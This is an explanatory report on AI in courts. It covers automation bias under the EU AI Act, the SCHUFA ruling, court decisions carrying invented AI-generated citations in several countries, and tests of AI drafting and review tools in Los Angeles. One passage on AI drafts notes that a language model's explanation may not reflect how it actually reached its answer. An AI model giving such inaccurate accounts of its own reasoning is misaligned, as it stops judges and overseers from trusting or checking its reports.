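Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The article doesn't explain how a provider should make someone aware of the bias, or how to tell whether this has worked. They see a considerable risk that providers will simply issue a warning, such as a line on the screen telling judges not to rely too heavily on the draft. Green's review of the research suggests that such a line would achieve little.

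Laux and Ruschemeier think a notice alone is not enough. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a measure that leaves overseers as unaware as before should not satisfy it. Ineffective oversight is hard to prove, however, because a single decision will rarely show why a judge made a mistake. If she signs a draft containing the wrong limitation period, she may have trusted the software too much or misunderstood the law herself. Re-running the process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think the most practical evidence is an expert's opinion on the conditions of oversight, including what the overseers were told and how quickly they approved each decision.

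Even an expert needs some idea of what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that legal proceedings offer no independent answer, because the only way to assess a judgment is through another legal procedure. They also warn that a provider who fears a fine may design the tool to make people distrust it. Judges would then reject some correct drafts as well as the wrong ones.

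Some errors are clear-cut, however, such as omitting a payment or relying on a repealed statute, so a court could test how often judges notice them. Suppose 20 judges each review ten drafts based on closed files, and two of each judge's drafts contain one such planted error. If the judges find 12 of the 40 errors, their detection rate is 30%, and the organisers can also count the correct passages that the judges made wrong. With so few errors, the true detection rate could plausibly lie between about 18% and 45%. At two hours a file, the test would take 400 hours of judges' time. A national court system could spare the time for a tool it uses everywhere, though perhaps not after every update.

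The main reply to the criticism is that technical standards may supply the missing test. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for high-risk systems, and a system that conforms to a standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias, so that providers have to keep up with it. The most demanding version would require an experimental test of each oversight arrangement, and a less demanding one would use a checklist of the bias's causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would require the experimental test for every high-risk system.

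The reply depends on standards that mostly do not exist yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, but it is unlikely to settle how many errors a judge should catch. The others were still in development.

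### The postponement to December 2027

The Act's high-risk duties for courts were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, amended the Act, partly because the standards and national enforcement systems were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, including those for the administration of justice, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). This date doesn't depend on the standards being ready, so courts may have to arrange effective oversight before a standard for it exists.

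A high-risk system already in use before the deadline comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software, says that older systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, but Mondaq considers the dates for public authorities unclear. If Modulos is right and courts count as public authorities, a court that installed a drafting tool in November 2027 and left it unchanged would not have to meet the high-risk duties until 32 months after the deadline.

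Article 4 already places a duty on providers and deployers concerning AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI with an understanding of its risks. As Gültekin-Várkonyi notes, this duty applies regardless of risk category, so it also covers a court's use of an anonymiser. The 2026 amendment weakened the duty by requiring deployers to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, rather than to ensure a sufficient level of it.

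### Solely automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is older than the AI Act, already limits how far a court can leave decisions to software. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A separate directive contains a similar rule for criminal matters. Since a judgment has legal effects, whether Article 22 covers it depends mainly on whether the decision was "solely" automated. If a judge's signature were enough to make a decision not "solely" automated, Article 22 would almost never apply to a court.

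The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, took a less formal approach in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score that estimated the chance of repayment. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA refused to reveal the details and argued that it only supplied information, while the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

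The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer can comply with the AI Act and still make decisions that count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Staff may still follow the system's output even if the deployer has trained them, warned them about automation bias and given them full power to override it. The AI Act concentrates on how providers and deployers set up oversight, while the SCHUFA judgment concerns what people do with the output.

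Suppose software drafts 1,000 payment orders and a judge signs 990 of them unchanged. A debtor who argues that her decisions draw strongly on the drafts can't prove it from the 99% agreement, because a careful judge would also sign 990 correct drafts. The logs that Article 26 will require would be better evidence. If they show that she finished all 1,000 in five hours, she spent an average of 18 seconds on each, which is too little time to compare a contract with a claim.

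The Court of Justice might not extend SCHUFA this far. The ruling concerned a probability score from a separate company, and a court that runs its own software and gives reasons for its judgments leaves less of a gap in protection. The debtor would also have trouble bringing the challenge. Data protection authorities cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so she would probably have to raise the point on appeal. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible to prove from outside that a human really made a decision, and the debtor would need the court's own records to prove that no human did. Even if she succeeded, a member state could pass a law authorising automated payment orders, provided it gave debtors suitable safeguards, such as the right to have a judge consider their objections.

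## Court decisions issued with invented citations

Invented citations are easier to detect than a judge's failure to read a draft before signing it, because anyone with a legal database can look up a citation. In 2025 and 2026, invented citations were found in decisions by courts in the United States, South Africa and India. Several of these courts already had a rule or routine that should have caught them.

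### Two federal orders that skipped review

On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in the drug company CorMedix. According to The Washington Times (2025), his opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases, quoted passages that those cases did not contain, and wrongly attributed statements to litigants. The defendants' lawyers pointed out the errors in a letter of 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day.

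Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked for an explanation. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research and told nobody. Neals had orally banned such use, and the law school had banned it too. Every draft was also supposed to go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but an early draft reached the docket, the court's record of the case, before it had gone through that process.

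Judge Henry Wingate's chambers in Mississippi made the same mistake three weeks later. On 20 July 2025 he temporarily blocked a state law that limits the teaching of diversity, equity and inclusion in schools. His order attributed invented text to the law and treated non-parties as litigants. Wingate (2025) told Grassley that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information about the case. An early draft had again gone onto the docket without review. Wingate replaced the order on 23 July after the state's lawyers asked him to correct it.

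Neither judge explained who had put the draft on the docket, or whether he had read it himself. The usual reviewers never checked these drafts, so the cases provide little evidence of how often reviewers catch false citations. Each chambers was able to issue an opinion without completing its own review. A lock like the one on printing in China's yuehe system would prevent this. For example, a federal court's filing system could reject an opinion until a second clerk records having checked it.

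Both judges tightened their procedures. Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing for all clerks and interns, and added levels of review. He excluded ordinary research tools from the ban because many now have AI built in. His citation-checking software also uses AI, so his clerks must verify its results. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors objected to the ban because they think courts have more to gain by adopting the technology. Staff can also ignore a ban, as the intern had already done.

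Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft before he sees it. His staff also print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach the cases to the final draft. This is a good way to catch invented cases, since Westlaw would not have them. But the errors reported in his own order concerned a statute and the identity of the parties, which printed cases would not have exposed. The second clerk might have found those errors if they had compared the draft with the statute and the case file.

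The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) had no general guidance on AI when either draft came out. It circulated interim guidance on 31 July, eleven days after Wingate's order. The guidance recommends that judges and staff independently verify all AI output and consider whether to disclose that they used AI.

Grassley, in *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, argued that it makes no difference whether an intern or a clerk generated the errors, since a lawyer cannot excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal. He is surely right about responsibility, but both judges were already responsible for their orders, and that did not stop the drafts from going out.

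Neals wrote that his quick withdrawal had avoided irreparable harm to the litigants. But the flawed version had been public for 23 days, and Above the Law's *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes* (2025) reports that shareholders in a case about another company had already cited it as persuasive authority. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* (2025) reports that Neals's corrected opinion, issued in late August, again refused to dismiss the suit.

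Both judges removed the flawed versions of their decisions from public view to protect later litigants, but this makes the mistakes harder to study. Wingate's order remained available because Mississippi's attorney general attached a copy to one of her filings.

### Orders that lawyers drafted in Georgia

In Georgia, the false citations came from lawyers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) explains that judges in many American state courts commonly rely on lawyers to draft their orders. The judge then has to review a text written by someone who wants a particular result.

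Nimat Shahid asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that it had been improper to notify her of the case through a published notice. The court refused in an order that a lawyer had apparently drafted and that relied on nonexistent cases. On 30 June 2025, the day Neals's draft reached the docket, Watkins (2025), writing for the Georgia Court of Appeals in *Shahid v. Esaam*, cancelled the order, sent the case back and penalised the lawyer.

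Less than eleven weeks later, another Georgia trial court signed an order with more false citations. Hannah Payne, who was serving a life sentence for murder, had asked for a new trial. The prosecutor used AI to write her briefs opposing the request and to draft the order denying it, without checking the citations. The Georgia Supreme Court first identified nine citations in the order to cases that did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for, and later found two more, according to its May 2026 ruling (FindLaw, *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*).

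The prosecutor's brief cited the same cases as her draft order. Comparing the two would not have revealed the invented citations, because she had produced both with the same software. The problem became public only when the Supreme Court questioned her at the hearing of Payne's appeal. At first she said she did not believe the citations had been in her version of the order.

The Supreme Court suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months and required her to take 12 extra hours of training. It also told the trial court to issue a new order that neither side's lawyers had written. This last measure addresses the cause most directly, though it takes more of the trial judge's time. Payne still had no decision on the merits of her appeal, although she was not responsible for the false citations.

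In June 2026 the Court of Appeals called it "regrettable" that another trial court had signed an order, this time drafted by the plaintiffs' lawyer, that cited an invented authority. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) also mentions a litigant who forfeited the right to complain that a court had relied on fictional cases, so an invented citation can survive an appeal even after someone has noticed it.

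Two judges in Fulton County, Georgia, now require certification of the citations in briefs and proposed orders, each only in that judge's own cases. Schwall (2025) introduced the requirement in *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations*, eleven days after the Shahid decision. Emadi (2026) did the same a year later in an order with the same title. Certification makes it easier to punish a lawyer who did not check the citations, but a careless lawyer may sign the certificate without checking them.

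### An acting judge in Johannesburg

In the South African schooling case, the false citations were in the judge's own judgment, issued in March 2026. A father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. In December 2025 an acting judge, a lawyer serving temporarily as a judge, refused and ordered the parents to keep the children at the private school. The March judgment, his second in the case, denied the father permission to appeal and put the order into effect while the father tried to appeal anyway.

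The father's lawyers sent the appeal court a list of 11 defects shortly before the hearing in May. The mother's lawyers agreed that it was accurate, and a court researcher and the senior librarian of the Johannesburg Society of Advocates confirmed it. Judge Ingrid Opperman's table of the defects has 12 rows, perhaps because one wrong reference appears twice. Eight rows list real cases with a wrong reference, and three list quotations that come wholly or partly from other cases. The remaining row lists *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, which the acting judge cited in five paragraphs but which does not exist.

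The appeal court made no finding that the acting judge had used AI. In *FJL v TGO*, Wright (2026) wrote for two of the three judges and declined to discuss the question. Opperman, who agreed with the result but gave separate reasons, thought AI was the most plausible explanation, certainly for the Lubbe case. She made no finding because he had not yet had a chance to explain himself.

Her caution was justified, because people also get references wrong without AI. Opperman's own judgment dates the same law report to 2014 in the table and 2024 in a footnote. A similar mistake could explain some of the eight wrong references, but would hardly explain a fictional case.

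The Johannesburg court tells acting judges in their induction programme to use AI with extreme care and not to rely on it for citations. But this safeguard depended entirely on the acting judge, and the appeal judges do not mention anyone assigned to read his draft before he released it. Opperman noted that a judge's citations are not tested by an opposing side, which is how a lawyer's false citations normally come out.

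Both sides accepted that the defects did not make the order void. Wright upheld it because moving the children in the middle of the school year would not be in their interests. Opperman reconsidered the matter using real authorities and reached the same result.

She also referred the acting judge to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers and keeps its power over him after his temporary appointment ends. She pointed out that simply not reappointing him would impose no sanction and put no finding on the public record. South Africa has no AI guidelines for judges yet, though its judiciary resolved in 2026 to finish a draft policy.

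### India treats it as misconduct

India's Supreme Court has taken a stricter position. In a property dispute in Andhra Pradesh, a trial court appointed a lawyer to record the property's physical features. The defendants objected to the lawyer's report, and in August 2025 the court rejected their objections, relying on four precedents. The defendants told the High Court that all four were fake. According to Verdictum, the High Court warned that trial courts using AI must stay vigilant and apply their own minds. It then decided the case on the merits and upheld the trial court's decision.

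On 27 February 2026 the Supreme Court of India took up the case in *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026). It declared that a decision based on fake judgments is not an error in decision-making but "would be a misconduct". When an appeal court finds an ordinary error, it can ask whether the decision is right anyway, as the High Court did. But if relying on fake precedents is misconduct, it has consequences even when the result is correct.

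The February order was interim. It barred the trial court from acting on the report in the meantime, but it did not punish the trial judge or set aside his decision. The Supreme Court asked the government's senior lawyers and the Bar Council of India to respond, and appointed a senior advocate to assist it.

The same two judges of the Supreme Court of India went further on 2 July 2026 in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). A company law tribunal had relied on six citations when it allowed a bank to start insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed a loan. Three were to judgments that do not exist, and the other three attached invented paragraphs to real judgments. The bank stated on oath that its lawyers had not supplied the citations and that the tribunal had found them through its own research.

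An appeal tribunal then reviewed the decision. It examined the guarantee and explained why the company was still liable, but it repeated all six citations in its own judgment. It may have been right about the guarantee. It seems to have concentrated on the parties' arguments and assumed the citations were real, since neither side had questioned them.

The Supreme Court held that a decision based on fake precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the precedents affected the result. It set aside both rulings without considering who should win and told the first tribunal to decide again, preferably within two weeks. By then, 22 months had passed since the original order.

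One argument for this strict rule is that nobody can reliably tell how much a false precedent influenced a judge. The rule also gives a losing party a good reason to check every citation. But it punishes the winning party, who may have had nothing to do with the mistake, and gives an easy ground of appeal to someone who deserved to lose. In the South African case, it would have reopened the question of where two children should go to school.

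Opperman quoted the Indian ruling at length but did not apply it. Instead, she decided the matter again using real law. This approach seems better whenever the appeal court has the facts it needs, because the parties get a properly grounded decision without starting over. It would not suit a case in which a new court has to hear the witnesses.

The Indian judges were also harder on lawyers than on other judges. They called it misconduct for an advocate to cite unverified AI precedents, but only a "serious lapse" for a judge to rely on them. They told the Bar Council to draw up principles and penalties for lawyers but gave no similar instruction for judges, although the tribunal had apparently found these citations itself. India's draft regulations on judicial AI may provide the missing rules for judges.

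### What a citation check finds

An invented case is the easiest of these errors to find. A checker needs the case file as well as a legal database to find some of the others.

| Error | Where it occurred | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | Shahid, Payne, Johannesburg, both Indian cases | Look up the reference |
| The case is real but the reference is wrong | Johannesburg | Look up the reference |
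| The case does not contain the quoted words | CorMedix, Johannesburg, the Indian tribunal | Open the case and search for the words |
| The case ended differently or does not support the point | CorMedix, Payne | Read the case |
| The text of a law is invented | Mississippi | Open the statute |
| Someone is wrongly named as a party or credited with a statement | CorMedix, Mississippi | Compare the draft with the case file |

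If an order cites 12 cases and each reference takes a minute to look up, a clerk can confirm in 12 minutes that all the cases exist. Reading them all to check whether they support the points they are cited for would take six hours at half an hour per case. Most courts have time to look up every reference in every order, but can read only the cases that matter most to the result. Software can speed up the lookup. However, a judge who sees 12 confirmed references may wrongly assume that someone has also read the cases.

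The Johannesburg judgment also contained an error that no legal database could reveal. The acting judge wrote that the mother's junior counsel had given him some of the incorrect references, but both sides agreed that she had not. Her written argument supported this, since it contained none of the false references.

Checking every citation would not catch errors of reasoning. A judge can cite real cases accurately and still apply the wrong legal test or overlook decisive evidence. An invented citation is good evidence that nobody checked the draft properly, but it is weak evidence that the wrong side won, since Neals and the South African appeal judges kept the original result after removing the false authorities.

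### Why the cases give no failure rate

Damien Charlotin, who tracks invented AI material in legal cases worldwide, had recorded nearly 250 cases by August 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported at the time that only four involved judicial rulings. These were the two federal orders, a ruling from Georgia and a ruling from India. Courts issue far fewer documents than lawyers file, and a lawyer's filing goes straight to an opponent who wants to find fault with it, so these figures don't show that judges rarely issue invented citations or are much more careful than lawyers.

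The number of reported cases is the product of three quantities. Let *N* be the number of decisions that judges or their staff prepared with AI, *p* the share of those that went out with an invented citation, and *c* the chance that someone notices such a citation and makes it public. Then:

**reported cases = N × p × c**

We know only the left-hand side. If ten cases come to light, *p* could be almost anything:

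| AI-assisted decisions | If half of the cases come to light | If 1% come to light |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 0.1% |

*Illustrative share of AI-assisted decisions with an invented citation, if ten cases are reported.*

Nobody knows *N*, because most courts don't record when a judge or clerk uses AI. The survey of US federal judges mentioned earlier measured how many judges use AI, not how many decisions involved it. It isn't even certain that the South African judgment belongs in the count.

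The chance of detection, *c*, is also unknown and probably varies widely. In both federal cases, both Indian cases and the South African one, the losing side exposed the errors, and it had lawyers with a reason to look. A tenant without a lawyer who loses an eviction case is much less likely to look up the precedents in the judgment, and a winning party who discovers a false one has little reason to mention it. Errors in legal reasoning are even less likely to enter a database of AI mistakes, because they look the same whether a person or a program made them.

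Databases also record cases late. The trial court in Andhra Pradesh gave its decision in August 2025, but OECD's *Supreme Court Flags Use of AI-Generated Fake Judgments in Indian Trial Court* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, dates from March 2026, after the defendants had gone to two higher courts. Totals also depend on how a database counts incidents. The prosecutor in Payne's case put false citations into her trial briefs, the trial court's order and her appeal brief, which could count as one incident or several.

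A rising count is therefore hard to interpret. In March 2026 India's Supreme Court said that non-existent AI-generated judgments had become a worldwide problem of epidemic proportions, according to Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents*. The court may be right, but the count would also rise if more lawyers checked citations, even if judges' error rate stayed the same. Official figures are of little help. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts told Grassley that it knew of cases in which judges had taken action over AI in court filings, but that it did not systematically track them nationally.

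A court system could get a better estimate by looking up every citation in a random sample of its judgments. If it checked 3,000 judgments and found no invented case, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contained one. It should run the same check on judgments from before 2022, when few judges could have used a chatbot, to find out how many wrong references people produce on their own. The sample would give a rate for all judgments, whether or not anyone used AI to write them. This check would miss mistakes like the wrongly named litigants in Wingate's order, which a checker can find only with the case file.

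## Los Angeles: AI-drafted rulings and the checking of default judgments

The Los Angeles Superior Court chose to bring AI into its judges' work, whereas in the American cases of invented citations an intern, a clerk or a lawyer did so. Since February 2026, six of its civil judges and their research attorneys have tested Learned Hand, software that summarises motions, researches the law and drafts tentative rulings, which are provisional decisions that the court publishes before a hearing and may change afterwards. Researchers at Stanford worked with the same court on a narrower tool, which checks requests for default judgment against a list of legal requirements. They tested this tool in a controlled experiment, but nobody has published accuracy figures for Learned Hand.

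### What Learned Hand drafts

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County is the largest trial court in the United States, with nearly 600 judicial officers and about 1.2 million new cases a year. In the court's AI pilot, a judge uploads the papers for a motion, and the software organises the record, analyses the arguments and drafts a ruling. The software handles many kinds of civil motion, including motions for summary judgment, which ask the court to decide a case without a trial. Its developer, Learned Hand, says that every output links to its source in the case file. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* reports that the software can also draw on samples of a judge's writing style.

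The company says that another feature, Deep Verify, checks every sentence of a draft against the cases it cites. This should catch most invented citations, but not omissions. Links to sources don't guarantee accuracy either. Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* cites a 2024 Stanford study in which legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries. Both companies say their tools have improved significantly since then.

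The contract costs roughly $314,000 and runs into early 2027. Riverside County is running a smaller test for $10,000, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). Seven attorneys there use the software mainly for research memos, and the court says the software does not draft tentative rulings.

### Who reviews the drafts

Los Angeles judges must "review and edit" a draft before they adopt it as a tentative ruling. The duty to edit could add little to the duty to review, since a judge could meet it with a trivial change, such as to a comma. If the draft is already correct, editing it has no benefit and may introduce a mistake.

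The Los Angeles Times also reports that court officials promised an independent review of AI-assisted orders before publication. It doesn't identify the reviewer, and CalMatters's later account doesn't mention the promise. If the officials meant the judge's own review, they were repeating a duty they had already described. A research attorney who used the software to produce the draft would not be independent either. An attorney from another judge's chambers could provide an independent review, provided she received the motion papers as well as the draft.

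The parties may provide a better check, because they can read a tentative ruling and argue against it at the hearing. However, they may not know that AI drafted it.

California's rules on verifying AI output are stricter for court staff than for judges. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) requires any court that allows generative AI to have a policy under which staff must take reasonable steps to verify its output. Under a separate standard, judges "should" take such steps when deciding cases, including for material that others prepared for them, and should consider disclosing their use of AI.

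The Los Angeles court's policy requires disclosure only when AI has written an entire document. Since judges must edit every draft, no ruling in the pilot should require disclosure.

### No published results

The court evaluates the software every quarter. A spokesperson told CalMatters that it must meet the same expectations as law clerks and research attorneys, such as accurate research and sound analysis. The court has not said how many errors it would tolerate. As of May 2026, the company had published no results from its own tests for accuracy and bias, and it appears to have published none since.

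It is also unclear how realistic the pilot is. David Slayton, the court's chief executive, said that the six judges were using the software to help draft tentative rulings. The contract allows tests on live cases, but the spokesperson said that testing used motions the court had already decided. Both statements could be true if the judges were having the software redraft old rulings. In that case nobody is adopting the drafts, so the pilot can't show how carefully judges review drafts they are about to issue. The spokesperson added that the court was several months, if not years, from using such a tool regularly.

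One advantage of old motions is that the judge has already ruled on them without seeing the AI's draft. The court could count how often the draft reaches a different result and ask another judge to choose the better ruling without knowing which one the AI wrote. To find out whether drafts sway judges, the court would have to give these motions to judges who had never seen them, half with the AI's draft and half without.

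### The law-clerk comparison

Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, objects to giving judges an AI draft before they have taken a position. He told the Los Angeles Times that a proposed ruling greatly influences a judge at that stage, an effect known as anchoring. A Los Angeles judge outside the pilot, who spoke anonymously, also described this effect, saying that a judge who rejects the AI's proposal may still reason from it as a "reference point".

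The court's spokesman replied that research attorneys and law clerks have long summarised, researched and drafted for judges without taking over their decisions. The long history of this practice does not show that it is harmless. Hochman had included clerks in his objection, saying that their drafts influence judges too.

The reply is more convincing as a claim about what AI drafts would change. If judges already work from clerks' drafts, AI drafts add no new kind of influence, and the court need only ask whether they are as reliable as a clerk's and as easy to question. A judge can ask her clerk which argument was hardest to answer and get an honest account of the clerk's doubts. She can also ask the software, but a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Over a year she learns what a clerk tends to miss, whereas an update can change the software's errors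 overnight. A flaw in Learned Hand could also affect the cases of every judge who uses it, not just one judge's, as a clerk's blind spot does.

On the other hand, a court can test software on hundreds of old motions before relying on it, which it can't do with a new clerk. Shlomo Klapper, the company's founder, similarly argues that people can test his software for bias, though he doesn't claim that it is unbiased. Being able to test the software is a real advantage, but the public can't judge how large it is until someone publishes the tests.

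Hochman's objection is much weaker if the judge decides before seeing a draft. Samantha Jessner, one of the judges testing Learned Hand, told Wu that she decides first and then uses the AI draft as a starting point for writing up her decision. A federal judge in Texas and a state judge in Florida told Wu that they do the same. However, neither the state standard nor the court's duty to review and edit requires judges to decide before they see a draft.

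At a luncheon in March 2026, two judges who lead the court's criminal branch described the opposite order, according to a judge who attended. They said the software could generate tentative decisions for judges to consider on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. Slayton and Klapper denied to CalMatters that the court planned this. A spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits this use but said it had not begun. The contract also covers motions to suppress evidence in criminal cases.

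The work that courts most want to hand over to AI may be the hardest to check. When Klapper asked Riverside's managers which motions caused "the most pain", they suggested that in criminal cases he focus on motions with the largest paper records, such as challenges to death sentences. A summary saves the most time on very large files, but a judge is also least likely to notice what has been left out of a summary of those files.

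### How many federal judges use AI

Few federal judges say they use AI to draft rulings. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a random sample of 502 of the country's 1,738 active federal judges below the Supreme Court in December 2025, and 112 replied. Of those, 38.4% had never used any of the twelve AI tools listed in the survey for their work, and only 22.4% used AI daily or weekly. The most common use was legal research, at 30%. Only two judges (1.8%) used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. The share who used AI to "make decisions" was also 1.8%, but this figure is hard to interpret because the survey did not define the phrase.

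With 112 replies, the 60% figure could be off by about nine percentage points by chance alone. The 390 judges who did not reply are a bigger problem, since they may be less interested in AI or less willing to admit using it. Fifteen judges also gave inconsistent answers, reporting that they used one of the listed tools and then saying that they did not use AI in their work.

Judges know even less about their staff's use of AI. They reported that staff in 39.8% of chambers used it for legal research, but Jaitley and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, and some judges wrote that they did not know. About a quarter of judges had no official policy on AI in chambers, and a fifth formally prohibited it. One judge described a clerk who finished a research memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases it cited were fake. The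 clerk was well placed to notice because she had already done the research.

### The audit of 188 debt cases

Default judgments mostly raise simple legal questions, but usually nobody argues for the defendant. Only 6% of defendants in Los Angeles debt collection cases respond, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, a Stanford study published in July 2026. The court's research attorneys review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in these cases each year. The files average 55 pages, and the attorneys check each one against more than a dozen requirements in about four minutes, or less than five seconds per page.

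The 188 default judgments that the Stanford researchers audited had all gone to debt buyers, companies that purchase unpaid debts from lenders and then sue the borrowers. Three law students checked each requirement independently, using guidelines that lawyers had written with the court's judges and attorneys, and the researchers took the majority view. They found that:

- 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim brought after the four-year time limit or missing proof that the debt buyer owned the debt;
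- 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum;
- 32% had errors that the debt buyer should have corrected before judgment, such as no evidence for the debtor's last known address.

These percentages can't be added up, because one case may have several defects. A defect doesn't prove the defendant owed nothing, since a company may own a debt and forget to attach the proof. But a defendant can lose wages over a judgment the court should not have granted, and the researchers estimate that Los Angeles may issue more than a thousand erroneous debt judgments a year.

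The audit also gives a rare measure of how well a real court's review works. Of the audited cases, 92 were drawn at random from requests for default judgment, regardless of outcome. The court granted all 92, including six with defects serious enough to bar judgment, so its detection rate for such defects was zero out of six. With only six such cases, the true rate could be as high as about 40%, which would still be poor.

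Time is an obvious explanation. At four minutes each, 30,000 requests take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one full-time employee. The students in the audit took 14.1 minutes per case. At that pace, the court would need about two and a half more employees to read every request once. Even careful readers make mistakes. Two students who independently checked the last payment date and the time limit disagreed in 12% of cases, which is why the researchers used three.

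### What the assistant showed

The researchers then built a "Default Assistant" that checks seven requirements. For each part of a requirement, it displays a recommendation of "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", a short explanation, and quotations or tables from the file. The reviewer can click on a quotation to open the original page, usually with the passage highlighted. For the last payment date, for example, the assistant shows the sentence in the complaint that gives the date, with a link to the page.

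The assistant first converts the scanned file into text and retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant to a requirement. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, picks out the relevant passages. The software looks for each passage in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model then writes its recommendation using the passages that remain. This should keep invented quotations out of the explanation, but it doesn't help if the decisive page wasn't retrieved. The researchers report that such misses were rare in the cases they used for development.

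To test the assistant, the researchers recruited 66 law students for a four-hour session. All received 80 minutes of training, which a research attorney from the court had helped design. The researchers then randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant, in separate rooms. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Both groups saw the same files and the same checklist of requirements, and the system marked any item a student left unanswered as satisfied.

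The main comparison uses 204 case reviews from each group, or 408 in total. However, 66 students with 12 cases each would produce 792 reviews, and the study does not explain the difference.

### Accuracy and speed

Average accuracy per requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%. The study's headline figure of 6.0% is the relative increase. The share of wrong answers fell by nearly half. Review time fell by 12.8 seconds per requirement, or 25.9%.

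The students took about 5.8 minutes to check all seven requirements without the assistant and 4.3 minutes with it. Even with the assistant, they were slower than the court's own attorneys, who are more experienced but have only four minutes. The experiment doesn't show that the court could save a quarter of its time, and the court may need to spend any time saved on more careful checks.

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone |
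|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

*Accuracy by requirement, from* *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*.

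The last two columns matter most for a court that wants human review to improve an AI's work. Assisted students were on average only about one percentage point more accurate than the assistant alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the last requirement, whether the request matches the complaint, they did slightly worse than if they had accepted every recommendation. The experiment is good evidence that the assistant helps human reviewers, but much weaker evidence that reviewers improve on its recommendations.

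Accuracy figures also hide the difference between letting a bad case through and rejecting a good one. Of the 204 reviews in each group, 11 concerned cases with defects that should have barred judgment. The students' results on those defects can be compared with a hypothetical reviewer who approves everything:

| Reviewer | Defective cases let through (of 11) | Sound cases rejected (of 193) | Total mistakes |
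|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Students alone | 3 | about 35 | about 38 |
| Students with assistant | 2 | about 18 | about 20 |

*Calculated from the rates in the study; rounding makes the last two columns approximate.*

A reviewer who approves every case without opening the file makes the fewest mistakes, because serious defects are rare. The formula for the final error rate predicts this, but it counts both kinds of mistake equally, and they are not equally harmful. The assisted students caught nine of the defective cases but wrongly rejected about 18 sound ones, so their review is worthwhile if a wrong judgment does more than twice as much harm as a wrong rejection. For the unassisted students' review to be worthwhile, a wrong judgment would have to do more than four times as much harm.

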